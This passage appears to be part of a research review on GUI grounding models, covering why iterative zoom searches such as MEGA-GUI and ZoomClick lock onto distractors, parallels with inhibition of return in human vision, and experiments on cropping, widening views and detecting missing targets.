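MEGA-GUI's rule keeps a list of points and a count of errors, but no estimate of where else the target might be. An in-bounds prediction always moves the crop towards the predicted point, even if the model has chosen that point before. An out-of-bounds prediction changes the size of the crop but doesn't make any region more or less likely.

Adding a probability map would not be enough, because the update depends on knowing that a look has failed. A sonar operator can recognise an empty stretch of seabed, but a grounding model normally returns a point whether or not the target is there, so three repeated wrong answers look like three successful detections. The rule would need other evidence that the answer was wrong, such as AdaGround's check of whether a marked click is on the target. If the same model does the checking, it may repeat the error,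 and the search will have the same problem as with the two beacons.

### Inhibition of return in people

People also need to avoid searching the same place repeatedly. Inhibition of return, a delay in responding to a place that recently held a person's attention, may help them do this.

Posner and Cohen first demonstrated inhibition of return in 1984. As *Putting the “Return” Back in the Inhibition of Return Effect* describes, participants looked at the middle of three rectangles while one of the outer rectangles briefly brightened. They then pressed a key as soon as they saw a signal. If the signal came within 150 milliseconds, they responded faster when it appeared in the rectangle that had brightened. If it came after 300 milliseconds or more, they responded more slowly to a signal there than to one in the other outer rectangle. Attention had moved to the brightened rectangle and away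 again, and something then discouraged it from returning.

Posner and colleagues suggested that this could help people scan a scene for a target. *Visual search and the inhibitions of return* (Klein, Redden and Hilchey, 2023) describes Klein's 1988 test of the idea. Participants searched for a target that was either obvious at a glance or hard enough to find that they had to inspect the items one by one. After some searches, a small dot appeared, either where an item had been or in a place that had been empty. As Klein predicted, participants were slow to detect dots where they had already inspected an item, but only after a difficult search.

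Klein and his colleague MacInnes later used crowded pictures from the *Where's Wally?* books. People were slower to move their eyes to places they had recently looked at. This delay shrank with distance from those places and disappeared if the experimenters removed the picture. Wang and Klein's review of such studies, *Searching for inhibition of return in visual search*, found that the effect lasts for at least a second, or about four inspected items, as long as the scene stays visible.

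A computer model of human attention published by Itti and Koch in 2001 computes how conspicuous each part of an image is and moves attention to the most conspicuous part. Attention would stay there if nothing changed, so the model includes inhibition of return, which suppresses the last attended location and lets attention move to the next most conspicuous one. Such a step could matter for the loop in MEGA-GUI, which has no equivalent. After MEGA-GUI's model picks a distractor, the next crop still contains it, and nothing makes the model less likely to pick it again.

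Researchers disagree about how much inhibition of return guides real searches. A slower response to an old location doesn't necessarily mean that people go there less often. In *Temporal oculomotor inhibition of return and spatial facilitation of return*, Luke, Schmidt and Henderson (2013) tracked people's eyes as they viewed arrays of objects or words. Eye movements back to a recent location took longer to start but happened more often than chance would predict.

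*Look twice*, a study of eye movements in humans and monkeys, also found that the eyes often return quickly to an earlier location, which should be rare if inhibition is strong. Depending on the experiment, 29% to 84% of returns came after just one look elsewhere. Viewers also tended to look longer on the return visit, especially when they were searching for something.

Klein and colleagues still think that the effect makes search more efficient. They cite a 2022 study by Murziakova and colleagues, which found inhibition of return in four of five viewing tasks. Across the five tasks, stronger inhibition went with fewer return movements. Both sets of findings could be true if inhibition reduces returns but other influences, such as the need to check an item again, keep them common. Bayesian search gives a similar result when a single look is unreliable. A failed look lowers the probability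 that the target is in that region, but the searcher should still go back if the region remains the most likely place.

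## Experiments on what draws a model to the wrong region

A search locks onto a distractor only if something draws the model's first guess there and does so again on the next look. Researchers have tested possible causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the screenshot, the wording of the instruction or the elements near the target. Most of these tests allow only one guess, so they provide better evidence about wrong first guesses than about repeated ones.

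### Hiding parts of the screenshot

In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated the errors of TianXi-Action-7B, a grounding model that scored 51.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. A wrong click could mean that the model failed to recognise the target, or that it recognised the target and chose something else. To tell which, they divided the screenshot into a grid and asked the model to find the target 300 times per task, blacking out a different random set of cells each time. They then plotted the answers as a heat map. Each map took up to 20 minutes to compute, whereas Shapley values, a standard measure of how much each part of an input matters, would have taken about ten hours.

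Dense clusters on the map show where the model's answers tend to land when the rest of the image changes. If the answers cluster on the target or just beside it, the model has learned something about what the target looks like, and its mistake more likely comes from a bias. If they never do, the model probably hasn't learned what the target looks like. Zhang and colleagues sorted 50 errors this way.

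| Type of error | Description | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap | The model doesn't recognise the target | 7 (14%) |
| Precision bias | The model finds the target but lands consistently to one side | 10 (20%) |
| Ambiguity bias | Similar regions or misleading meanings distract the model | 27 (54%) |
| Other | No clear pattern | 6 (12%) |

Ambiguity bias is the closest match to the fixation that Kwak and colleagues describe, and it accounts for more than half of these errors. But the 50 errors are about 7% of the roughly 760 that this model made. Even if Zhang and colleagues picked them at random, the true share of ambiguity bias could be anywhere from 40% to 67%. They also give no numerical rule for reading the maps, so the sorting depends on judgement. Some of the masks must have covered the target, which forces the model to choose something else. A cluster away from the target may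 therefore be a fallback that the model would choose only when the target is hidden.

### Two explanations based on digits

Zhang and colleagues trace both biases to how such models write coordinates. The model produces 789 as three separate digits, and training rewards it for getting each digit right. If the correct coordinate is 789, an answer of 189 has one wrong digit but is off by 600 pixels, while 801 has three wrong digits but is off by only 12. Training therefore doesn't teach the model that an error in the first digit is far worse than one in the last.

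An error in the first digit of a coordinate moves the click by a multiple of 100 pixels, regardless of what is there. This could explain why some clicks land far from the target, but not why they would land on something similar to it. If such errors were the main cause of ambiguity bias, wrong and right coordinates would often differ in a single digit, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often they do.

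Their explanation of precision bias is also incomplete. Whole-number coordinates can't be more precise than one pixel, as they point out, but the errors reach tens or hundreds of pixels. Loss of detail when a system shrinks a large screenshot seems a more likely cause.

### How much the correction recovered

The paper's method, also called BAMI, is designed to correct the two biases without retraining the model. To counter precision bias, it crops the screenshot around the first prediction and has the model predict again. To counter ambiguity bias, it hides the pixels inside the predicted box and has the model predict again, repeating this until there are two or three candidates. A second model, GPT-5 in the main test, then picks the candidate that best fits the instruction.

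| Method | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| TianXi-Action-7B alone | 51.9% |
| With cropping | 55.2% |
| With a choice between candidates | 54.3% |
| With both | 57.8% |

The full method gained 5.9 points, or about 93 tasks. Its two parts gained 3.3 and 2.4 points separately, which adds up to almost the same total and suggests that they mostly fix different errors.

These gains are much smaller than expected from the diagnosis. If ambiguity bias caused 54% of all errors, removing it completely would add 26 points, but choosing between candidates added only 2.4. Cropping recovered 3.3 of the 9.6 points attributed to precision bias. The target may often have been missing from the candidates, or GPT-5 may have picked the wrong one. The 50 errors may also have been unrepresentative.

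Part of the gain comes from GPT-5's own knowledge of interfaces, not just from removing a bias in the grounding model. With a plain prompt, the full method reached 55.7%, and rules about typical interfaces and step-by-step comparison added the rest of the gain. An 8-billion-parameter model trained for selection reached 56.2%, so the method doesn't need a very large model. The gains were larger for weaker grounding models. OS-Atlas-7B rose from 18.9% to 41.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 40.8% to 51.9%.

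### Asking the same model again

To get several candidates, the system in *BAMI* hides each box the model predicts before asking again. The paper's supplement explains why Zhang and colleagues didn't use the simpler method of asking repeatedly with some randomness in the answers. Random sampling sometimes picks a next piece of the answer that the model didn't score highest, but in these grounding models the top option scored so far above the second that sampling made little difference. In their example, the sampled boxes overlapped almost completely, whereas hiding each box produced new ones spread across the screen.

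This suggests that a second look may land on the same distractor because the model strongly prefers it and nothing in an unchanged image weakens that preference. However, the evidence is one illustration, with no count of how often this happens. It also concerns repeated guesses on the same image, whereas an iterative search changes the crop each time.

Other results suggest that many errors are less stable. *SPECTRA* (2026) describes a system that disturbs the visually important parts of a screenshot to help tell right answers from wrong ones. Failed attempts then scattered more than successful ones, whereas we would expect them to scatter less if most failures were fixations. A minority of failures could still return to one spot.

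In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) changed the appearance of web pages for 390 tasks, including the style and order of buttons. When the instruction described the target by its position relative to another element, the accuracy of the grounding model GTA1-7B changed by only 0.3 points, but its result changed on 21.5% of the tasks. Nearly as many errors became correct as correct answers became errors. Errors that disappear when the page looks different depend on details of the view, so a new crop might remove some of them too.

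Repeated coordinates can also have causes unrelated to a distractor. *GUI-Primitives* (2026), a study of spatial errors in grounding, found that Llama-3.2 clicked at (0, 0) on about half the items, apparently as a way of giving no answer. It also notes that some commercial services shrink large screenshots and return coordinates for the smaller copy. A system that doesn't convert these coordinates back will make the same kind of error on every look. Both problems could resemble fixation in a list of predicted points from a search like MEGA-GUI's.

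### Look-alike and missing targets

If similar elements draw models away from the target, accuracy should be low on screens that contain a close look-alike. Zhang, Jing and colleagues built GUI-HalluBench to test this (*Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, 2026). The benchmark has 2,000 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In about 40% of them, the target appears alongside something easily confused with it, such as a "Polyline" icon near a "Polyline Arrow" icon. In the other 60%, the target doesn't exist and the model should refuse.

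On the look-alike tasks, the best existing model, GUI-Owl-7B, was right 66% of the time in English and 67% in Chinese. GPT-4o scored 47% and 45%. These results are not far from the 50% a model would score by narrowing its choice to two elements and guessing. But the benchmark scores every miss as zero, whether the click landed on the look-alike or on empty space, so we can't tell how many errors the look-alikes caused.

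The cases with missing targets are more directly relevant to repeated errors, because only a refusal could warn a system that its crop no longer contains the target. In GUI-HalluBench, UI-TARS-7B failed to refuse in about 60% of these cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B in about 31%. The prompt asked for coordinates only, which may have discouraged refusals, but a search rule that requires a point from every prediction could discourage them in the same way.

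Liu et al. give a comparable figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that fixated in MEGA-GUI. It correctly refused 21 of the 54 OSWorld-G tasks that had no target (38.9%). Several specialised grounding models in the same comparison never refused correctly.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues also asked models to list every element on the screen with its position. Models that did this well tended to do better on the look-alike and missing targets. This is a correlation across models, and general ability could explain both. A small experiment gives some support to a causal link: when the prompt told Qwen3-VL-8B to list the elements before answering, its average score rose from 66.0% to 67.7%.

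### Describing the same target differently

The instruction itself can point a model towards the wrong element. Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?* with the GUI Grounding Sensitivity Benchmark, which contains 100 Windows screenshots and 1,712 instructions, about 17 for each target. One instruction might name a button, and another might describe its appearance or neighbours. GPT-4.1 wrote the instructions, and people reviewed them.

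Jandial and colleagues compared these varied descriptions with smaller changes in language, such as misspellings, synonyms and paraphrases. They also cropped each screenshot around the target and, in a separate test, shrank the screenshot to a window on a desktop background. The table gives the percentage of clicks that missed the target for four of the 12 models, including OpenAI's Operator agent.

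| Model | Varied descriptions | Small language changes | Varied descriptions, cropped image | Varied descriptions, window on a desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 14.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 38.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 46.8% | 73.1% |

Jandial and colleagues found that different descriptions caused many more errors than misspellings and synonyms, which did little harm. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because they introduced misspellings and synonyms only into the clearest instructions.

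The wrong clicks usually landed near the target. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B was given different descriptions of the same target, its farthest click was on average only 1.3 times the target's diagonal from the centre of its clicks. A different description therefore tended to move the click to a neighbouring element. A large crop around such a click would still contain the target, so these errors would matter more in the last step of a search than in the first. Cropping around the known target brought no clear benefit, presumably because its neighbours stayed in view.

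Instructions that mention another element are especially difficult. In the unaltered web tasks and their variants, Wang, Sikka and colleagues replaced direct instructions such as "click on the Submit button" with indirect ones such as "click on the button above Email". Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 percentage points across three related models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest drop, to 35%, even though it scores 89.7% on ScreenSpot-V2, an easier grounding benchmark.

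*GUI-Primitives* describes one way a model is drawn to the wrong region, which it calls anchor-collapse. The model clicks on or near an element that the instruction mentions only as a landmark, instead of on the target. An iterative search can repeat this error at each step because the model receives the same instruction with every crop. If the landmark is the word "Email" and the first crop centres on it, the next crop still contains that word, now larger.

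A single word can have a similar effect. Liu et al. give the example of "clear the search", where the target is a small cross next to the search bar. The word "clear" may instead lead the model to a recycle bin elsewhere on the screen.

### Position within the image

Models may also judge some parts of an image less well than others. In *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a cursor-in-box test to remove everything else that might confuse a model. They showed models a red box and a black mouse cursor on a white background and asked whether the cursor was inside the box. They placed the box at many positions across the image and, for each one, tried five cursor positions inside the box and others just outside it.

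Zhao and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which is high only when the model recognises most of the cursors inside the box and rarely says yes to those outside. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored well when the box was near the centre of the image and poorly when it was near the edges. The task contains no small icons, look-alikes or difficult words, so the difference must come from how the model handles position. Their model, GUI-Cursor, which they trained to find targets by moving a cursor, scored better across the image without any training on this test.

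A bias towards the centre could make an iterative search harder to correct. Each crop moves towards the predicted point, so a wrong guess leaves the target closer to an edge. In the earlier example with the distractor at (700, 1600), the icon is only 110 pixels from the right edge and 90 from the top at the model's third prediction. If the model judges such positions poorly, it is less likely to notice the icon before the next crop removes it. This is an inference, because the test measures yes-or-no answers about a drawn cursor, and nobody has shown that the same bias affects where Gemini clicks.

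### What attention maps show

Attention weights determine how strongly a model draws on each part of an image as it produces its answer. Some systems use a map of these weights to choose the crop. Liu et al. record the weights just before the model writes each coordinate of a box. They slide a fixed-size window over the map and crop where the total weight is highest. They then enlarge the crop and repeat the process for up to three rounds.

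On ScreenSpot-Pro, the larger version of this system scored about 52% with the zoom and 20% without it, so the attention map must have pointed to the right area in many tasks. But the zoom also enlarges the image and removes distractors, so this comparison doesn't show that attention is a better guide than the model's predicted point. Liu et al. assume that the strongest attention marks the target, and the search goes wrong when it doesn't. Because the window's score is a sum, a group of similar elements with moderate weights can outscore a single target with a high weight.

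A model can also attend to the right area without identifying the right element. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes a model that grounds through attention. In one of the paper's examples, the model found a dense group of tools but missed the correct icon. In another, in Word, it ignored the open "Paragraph" window and chose a button elsewhere that has the same function but wasn't clickable.

A bright spot on an attention map doesn't prove that the model chose an element because of what was at that spot. In *Look Where You're Told*, Kim, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that attention weights sometimes have little to do with a feature's importance, and that researchers can change the weights without changing the answer much. Others have replied that such findings depend on how researchers test the connection. Kim and colleagues add that attention may follow superficial cues or spread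 over several buttons that look alike.

Researchers trained models so that the attended part of the image had to contain enough information to reconstruct the instruction. This raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 0.2 to 3 points, so attention that fits the instruction better may help a little. A stronger test of cause would change part of the image and record whether the click moves, as BAMI's masks do. To test this for fixation, researchers would need to hide the suspected distractor during an actual search and see whether the next prediction goes to the target.

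### Pop-ups and other added distractors

Some researchers add a distractor deliberately, which gives better evidence of its effect than finding one after a failure. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier study, *Caution for the Environment*, in which pop-ups and similar distractions led both general-purpose agents and specialised GUI agents away from the user's goal. Better perception did not reliably protect them, which suggests that a model can notice the right element and still not choose it.

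Those agents received only screenshots. *MIRAGE-Bench* cites other work in which agents were more robust when they also received an accessibility tree, a text description of the elements on the screen. A pop-up may cover part of a screenshot, but the tree usually lists it as extra entries at the end and still includes the rest of the page. A purely visual search doesn't have the tree as a second source of information.

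The design of a pop-up affects how much a distraction test can show. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) points out that earlier studies relied on fixed pop-ups, which agents often couldn't close. An agent that keeps clicking on one may simply have no way past it. The study instead uses pop-ups that agents can close and that fit the task in progress. *AgentHijack* (2026) tests a wider range of disturbances during computer tasks, including stray marks and reduced resolution, and *RealGUINoise* (2026) tests common interface disturbances on several platforms.

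These tests involve whole agents, so a click on a pop-up isn't necessarily a grounding error. The planner may have instructed the grounding model to deal with the pop-up first. Jandial and colleagues avoid this problem in their desktop background test by giving the model a fixed instruction. Adding the background roughly doubled the error rate for Operator and UI-TARS-1.5-7B. But putting the screenshot in a smaller window also shrinks the target, so the added clutter may account for only part of the increase.

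### Single guesses and repeated guesses

The experiments differ in how close they come to measuring fixation over several steps of a search.

| Experiment | Predictions or steps | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden parts of the screenshot | 300 separate predictions on altered copies | Where the answers clustered |
| Random sampling | Several predictions on the same image | Overlap between boxes, in one example |
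| Look-alikes and varied descriptions | One prediction per instruction | Accuracy, or distance between clicks |
| Cursor in a box | One yes-or-no answer per image | Correct judgements at each position |
| Pop-ups during tasks | Many task steps | Whether the agent was distracted |
| Moving a cursor | Up to 4 or 10 search steps | Accuracy of the final position |

Only the last of these tested a sequence of guesses in which each depended on the one before. Zhao and colleagues showed untrained models a screenshot with a cursor on it and let them move the cursor until they judged that it was on the target. After each move, the model received a new image with the cursor moved, so it could see where its guess had landed. The searches described earlier don't normally show this.

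GPT-4o improved from 17.5% with a single guess to 21.7% with up to ten moves, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 88.8% with a single guess to 36.3% with up to four moves. A model that usually finds the target in one guess can therefore do much worse when it has to check and revise its answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training Qwen to produce coordinates directly did not give it a robust understanding of the screen.

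Qwen might have repeated a wrong position, moved away from a correct one or wandered around the screen. The accuracy figures don't distinguish these, so the drop doesn't show that it fixated. Zhao and colleagues penalised repeated positions when they trained GUI-Cursor, but they don't report how often the untrained models repeated one. The closest available count comes from Phoulady and Phoulady's comparison of two predictions, in which about half of the repeated failures landed in nearly the same place.

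## Experiments on zooming in and zooming out

When a GUI agent zooms in on part of the screen and guesses again, it corrects many wrong first guesses but also replaces a few right ones with wrong ones. Researchers have counted both effects, mostly on ScreenSpot-Pro, and some have tested whether zooming back out fixes the errors that zooming in introduced. Zooming out usually helps less than zooming in, partly because the agent has no reliable way to tell when the target is outside its crop.

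### What a single zoom repairs and spoils

Phoulady and Phoulady recorded their grounding model's answer before and after one zoom on every ScreenSpot-Pro task. Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 82.7%. The zoom corrected 184 of the model's 416 wrong answers and changed 42 of its 1,165 correct answers to wrong ones.

Cropping can turn a correct answer into a wrong one by hiding the toolbar or panel that identifies the target. These errors are fairly easy to catch because the predicted point usually moves a long way after the crop. In 38 of the 42 cases, the points predicted before and after cropping were far enough apart for the system's disagreement check to flag them.

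How much zooming helps depends on the screens. Kwak and colleagues measured the effect of MEGA-GUI's zoom alone, before any enlargement or rewriting, with UI-TARS-72B making the final click.

| Benchmark | Whole screenshot | After MEGA-GUI's zoom |
|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 37.1% | 65.6% |
| OSWorld-G | 55.7% | 57.8% |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 90.3% | 89.4% |

On ScreenSpot-V2, the easiest of the three, zooming slightly hurt performance. The model could already find most targets, so cropping could help only a little and could still cut off part of the screen it needed. Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast with their model, GUI-Cursor. Cropping around its first guess raised accuracy from 45.3% to 56.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only from 93.6% to 93.9% on ScreenSpot-V2.

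### How ZoomClick narrows its view

In *Zoom in, Click out*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a search called ZoomClick, which works with existing models and needs no training. It has four steps:

1. The model predicts a point on the whole screenshot, then one on each of four tiles, made by cutting the screenshot in half both ways.
2. The system finds the tile point nearest to the whole-screen point. If the two are closer than a set threshold, the search starts from the tile point. Otherwise it starts from the whole-screen point.
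3. The system crops a window half as wide and half as high around that point, with a minimum side of 768 pixels, and the model predicts again.
4. The system crops once more in the same way, and the next prediction becomes the click.

Jiang and colleagues call the starting point depth 1, so this search ends at depth 3. It takes seven predictions, five of them for the starting point. The table compares the search on ScreenSpot-Pro with a single prediction and with the same narrowing without the tiles. UI-Venus is a family of models built to operate interfaces.

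| Model | One prediction | Narrowing only, depth 3 | With the four tiles, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-72B | 61.4% | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| UI-Venus-7B | 50.3% | 63.9% | 64.5% |

Most of the gain came from narrowing. UI-Venus-7B did slightly better still, reaching 65.7%, when the system allowed crops as small as 384 pixels. Accuracy improved more on icons than on text. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy rose from 24.0% to 48.8% on icons and from 72.6% to 86.5% on text.

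The gains were smaller on UI-Vision, a benchmark of desktop software in which many instructions describe a target by its function or position. UI-Venus-72B's score rose from 36.8% to 42.5%. The paper's text gives the starting score as 25.5%, but its results table lists that score for a different model, UI-TARS-72B.

### What the agreement test can correct

The comparison with the tiles helped Qwen3-VL-32B most. At depth 2, after one crop, it raised accuracy from 67.2% to 71.3%, a gain of 4.1 points. The gain shrank to 3.2 points at depth 3 and 2.7 at depth 4. For the two UI-Venus models, it was never more than 1.5 points. Without the comparison, Qwen3-VL-32B reached only 69.1% at depth 4, which is less than it achieved with the comparison at depth 2.

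Jiang and colleagues present the test as an early correction that gives the search a reliable start, but it can correct only small errors. The system accepts a tile point only if it lies close to the whole-screen point, within 50 pixels in the best run with UI-Venus-72B. If the first guess is on the wrong side of the screen, any accepted point will be there too. The gain must therefore come mainly from a more precise start or a cleaner view of the same area, and the test offers little protection against a distractor that the model selects in both views.

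A variant of the test could move the search much further. The system marked all five points on the screenshot with numbered red circles and asked Qwen3-VL-32B to choose the best one. At depth 2, accuracy fell to 61.9%, 5.3 points lower than with no test. UI-Venus-72B also lost 3.7 points with this variant. Letting a model jump to a distant candidate evidently spoiled good starts more often than it corrected bad ones.

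Jiang and colleagues chose the 50-pixel cut-off by measuring how far the predicted point moved between successive zooms. The average distance was 8 pixels when both predictions were right and 207 pixels when only one was. A cut-off of about 50 pixels separated these two kinds of pair 92% of the time. The comparison left out pairs in which both predictions were wrong, including every case of fixation, where a model returns to the same wrong point. The 92% therefore doesn't show that a small movement means a right answer. MEGA-GUI's convergence rule also uses 50 pixels.

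### How much context to keep

A closer view shows more detail but less of the surroundings, and the best balance differs between models. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65.2% with no minimum crop size, and its accuracy rose steadily to 72.3% as the minimum grew to 1,024 pixels. UI-Venus-7B did best with a minimum of 384 pixels and scored nearly three points lower at 896. Jiang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model, relies on the wider layout, while the specialised UI-Venus-7B learned to recognise small controls and loses accuracy as more background enters the view.

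If a crop would extend past the edge of the screen, the system can slide it back inside or shrink it until it fits with the predicted point still in the middle. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.1% with sliding and 63.6% with shrinking. Toolbars and side panels often lie near an edge, where a shrunken crop may contain almost nothing except the first guess. If that guess is wrong, the next prediction is unlikely to correct it.

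Another way to preserve context is to tell the model about its previous guess. Jiang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| Information about the previous round | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1% |
| A red cross on the previous click | 51.0% |
| A neutral sentence giving its position | 49.8% |
| A sentence encouraging the model to correct it | 48.3% |
| The previous image and click | 19.0% |

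Every way of recording past guesses in the prompt made the model less accurate, even the sentence that invited a correction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these records often anchor the model to its earlier errors. They don't report how often the model returned to the earlier point, so the accuracy figures don't establish anchoring. The drop to 19.0% could also have come from confusion between two images, which Nguyen saw when supplying the whole screenshot with each crop.

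### Five groups of tasks in GUIZoom-Bench

The same paper introduces GUIZoom-Bench, which sorts the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks by how the answer changes as the view narrows. Jiang and colleagues ran ZoomClick with UI-Venus-72B for four steps on every task and marked each step right or wrong.

| Group | UI-Venus-72B's answers over the four steps |
|---|---|
| Easy, normal | Right from the start and stays right |
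| Easy, mislead | Right at the start, then wrong after zooming |
| Hard, normal | Wrong at the start, then right and stays right |
| Hard, mislead | Wrong at the start, then right, then wrong again |
| Hardest | Never right |

The two "mislead" groups contain the tasks where zooming in made UI-Venus-72B lose a target it had already found. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to missing context and to distractors that stand out more in a narrow view. They then ran other models on the same groups.

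| Model and group | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, easy mislead | 23.8% | 35.7% | 45.2% | 47.6% |
| UI-Venus-7B, easy mislead | 31.0% | 38.1% | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, easy mislead | 19.0% | 26.2% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, hard mislead | 21.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 54.1% |
| UI-Venus-7B, hard mislead | 18.9% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 29.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, hard mislead | 18.9% | 24.3% | 21.6% | 18.9% |

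Jiang and colleagues cite UI-Venus-7B's fall from 35.1% to 29.7% on the hard group as evidence that specialised models are vulnerable to distractors. They describe a steady drop from depth 1 to depth 4, but the model's accuracy rose from 18.9% at depth 1 to 35.1% at depths 2 and 3, and fell only at depth 4, where it was still higher than at depth 1.

The fall is also small in absolute terms. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of tasks out of 42 in the easy group and 37 in the hard group, so those are almost certainly the group sizes. UI-Venus-7B went from 13 right answers to 11, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B went from nine to seven. Together the two groups are about 5% of ScreenSpot-Pro.

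A more basic limitation is that the groups are based on UI-Venus-72B's answers alone. A task belongs to a mislead group because that model found the target and then lost it. The same tasks are just rather hard for Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy on them more than doubled with zooming. Qwen3-VL-32B also solved about a quarter of the "hardest" tasks, which UI-Venus-72B never got right. Measuring how often zooming misleads another model would require regrouping the tasks by that model's own answers.

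The paper's failure examples are closer to the behaviour in the MEGA-GUI case report. For the instructions "Update style" and "Overlap Constraint", the crop still contained the target and plenty of context, but the model drifted to a conspicuous, unrelated element. For "Unpin the first mail entry" and "View oldest logs", several nearly identical elements lay side by side, and the model tended to choose the most prominent or central one. Jiang and colleagues attribute the first pair of failures to unfamiliar layouts and the second to weak handling of words such as "first". These explanations are plausible, but they are based on only four images. In the first pair, a wider crop would not have given the model anything it lacked, because the target was already in view.

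### What zooming out adds to MEGA-GUI

Kwak and colleagues compared MEGA-GUI's search, which can zoom in and out, with a version that could only zoom in. On ScreenSpot-Pro, MEGA-GUI's search was more accurate in all twelve combinations of models and settings they tested, by 1.14 to 4.36 percentage points and by 2.22 on average.

That average is about 35 of the 1,581 tasks. The twelve comparisons reuse the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent trials, but their consistent direction makes a chance result unlikely. The figures are net gains, so they can't be used to count how many searches zooming out rescued and how many it harmed. They also cover all out-of-bounds predictions. Under MEGA-GUI's rule, a search that repeats a wrong answer inside its crop never triggers a zoom-out, so this experiment doesn't test recovery from that kind of fixation.

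MEGA-GUI zooms in by trimming the sides farthest from the predicted point. When Kwak and colleagues replaced this with a symmetric crop, the containment rate fell from 89.7% to 81.7%, a loss of about 127 targets. Some of those targets would have led to wrong clicks anyway, but the effect is still several times the average benefit of zooming out.

The size of each zoom mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly at all for two other models.

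| Model | Containment with 10% zooms | With 20% zooms | With 30% zooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7% | 86.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen-VL-2.5-72B | 85.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 82.5% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

With 30% zooms, Gemini needed about half as many predictions, but its containment fell by 8.4 points, meaning it lost roughly 130 more targets. This is probably because its individual guesses are rough. Given a whole ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot and one attempt, it hit the target only 7% of the time. Rough guesses do less harm with small zooms, because each zoom removes only a narrow strip and later predictions can correct the error. A 30% zoom can remove the target after one bad guess. Qwen and UI-TARS were less affected, probably because many of their searches ended early regardless of zoom size.

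Slow narrowing may therefore account for much of the benefit that Kwak and colleagues attribute to zooming out. The experiments don't fully separate the two effects, since a search that zooms in by smaller steps also makes more predictions and has more chances to zoom out.

### A wider last look

Phoulady and Phoulady's system, GroundCascade, tests widening more directly. If two grounding models still disagree after each has made one prediction on the whole screen and one on a crop, a third step widens the view to a window around all four points, at least half as wide and half as high as the screen. The system then asks for a new prediction without marking the earlier ones. The table shows how this last prediction changed the answers.

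| Benchmark | Tasks given the wider view | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 99 | 27 | 9 |
| OSWorld-G | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| UI-Vision | 595 | 70 | 75 |

The wider view clearly improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. On UI-Vision, which Phoulady and Phoulady tested with different models, it slightly lowered accuracy, mainly on instructions about spatial relations. There, reconsidering answers with the wider view corrected 17% of the wrong ones but made 39% of the right ones wrong.

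The result also depended on when the system widened its view. Phoulady and Phoulady calculated that applying the same step to the 291 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks where the two models agreed would have reduced the number of correct answers by 24. A wider view brings back the distractors that cropping removed, so it helps only when there is good reason to doubt the current answer.

The wider view seldom led to the target when all four earlier predictions were wrong. It did so in six of 40 such cases, out of 99 ScreenSpot-Pro cases in total.

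Many repeated errors would not call for a wider view, because the crop already contains the target. On ScreenSpot-Pro, 117 of the first model's wrong answers on the crop lay close to its answer on the whole screen, which was also wrong in 113 cases. In 72 of the 117 cases (more than 60%), the crop contained the whole target, enlarged, and the model still chose the wrong place. The crop missed the target entirely in 43 cases and cut through it in two, so perfectly detecting these cases would have helped with at most 45 of the errors.

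### Detecting that the target is missing

For those remaining cases, a search could widen its view whenever the model reported that the target was absent, but grounding models often fail to report this. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), a multi-platform benchmark, calls this failure over-compliance and lists it as a critical deficiency when an instruction is impossible or contradicts the screen.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether GUI-Cursor could detect that its crop had excluded the target. On large screens, the system crops a window of about 1920 × 1080 pixels around its first guess and cannot zoom out afterwards. The target lies outside this window in about 10.3% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. MEGA-GUI's crops exclude the target in the same share of tasks, although they are smaller and chosen differently.

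They gave the model each crop with its instruction and asked whether the crop contained the target element. The model had not been trained for this question. It correctly answered "no" for 31% of the crops without the target, but also answered "no" for 20% of the crops that contained it.

The second figure is more harmful than it seems because most crops contain the target. Out of 1,000 tasks, about 897 crops would contain it and 103 would not.

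| | Model answers "missing" | Model answers "present" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target missing | 32 | 71 | 103 |
| Target present | 179 | 718 | 897 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

There would be 32 true alarms and 179 false ones, so an alarm would be right only 15% of the time. The chance that the target is missing is 10.3% before asking the question, so an alarm would add little information. The answer "present" would add almost as little, since it would lower that chance only to 9%.

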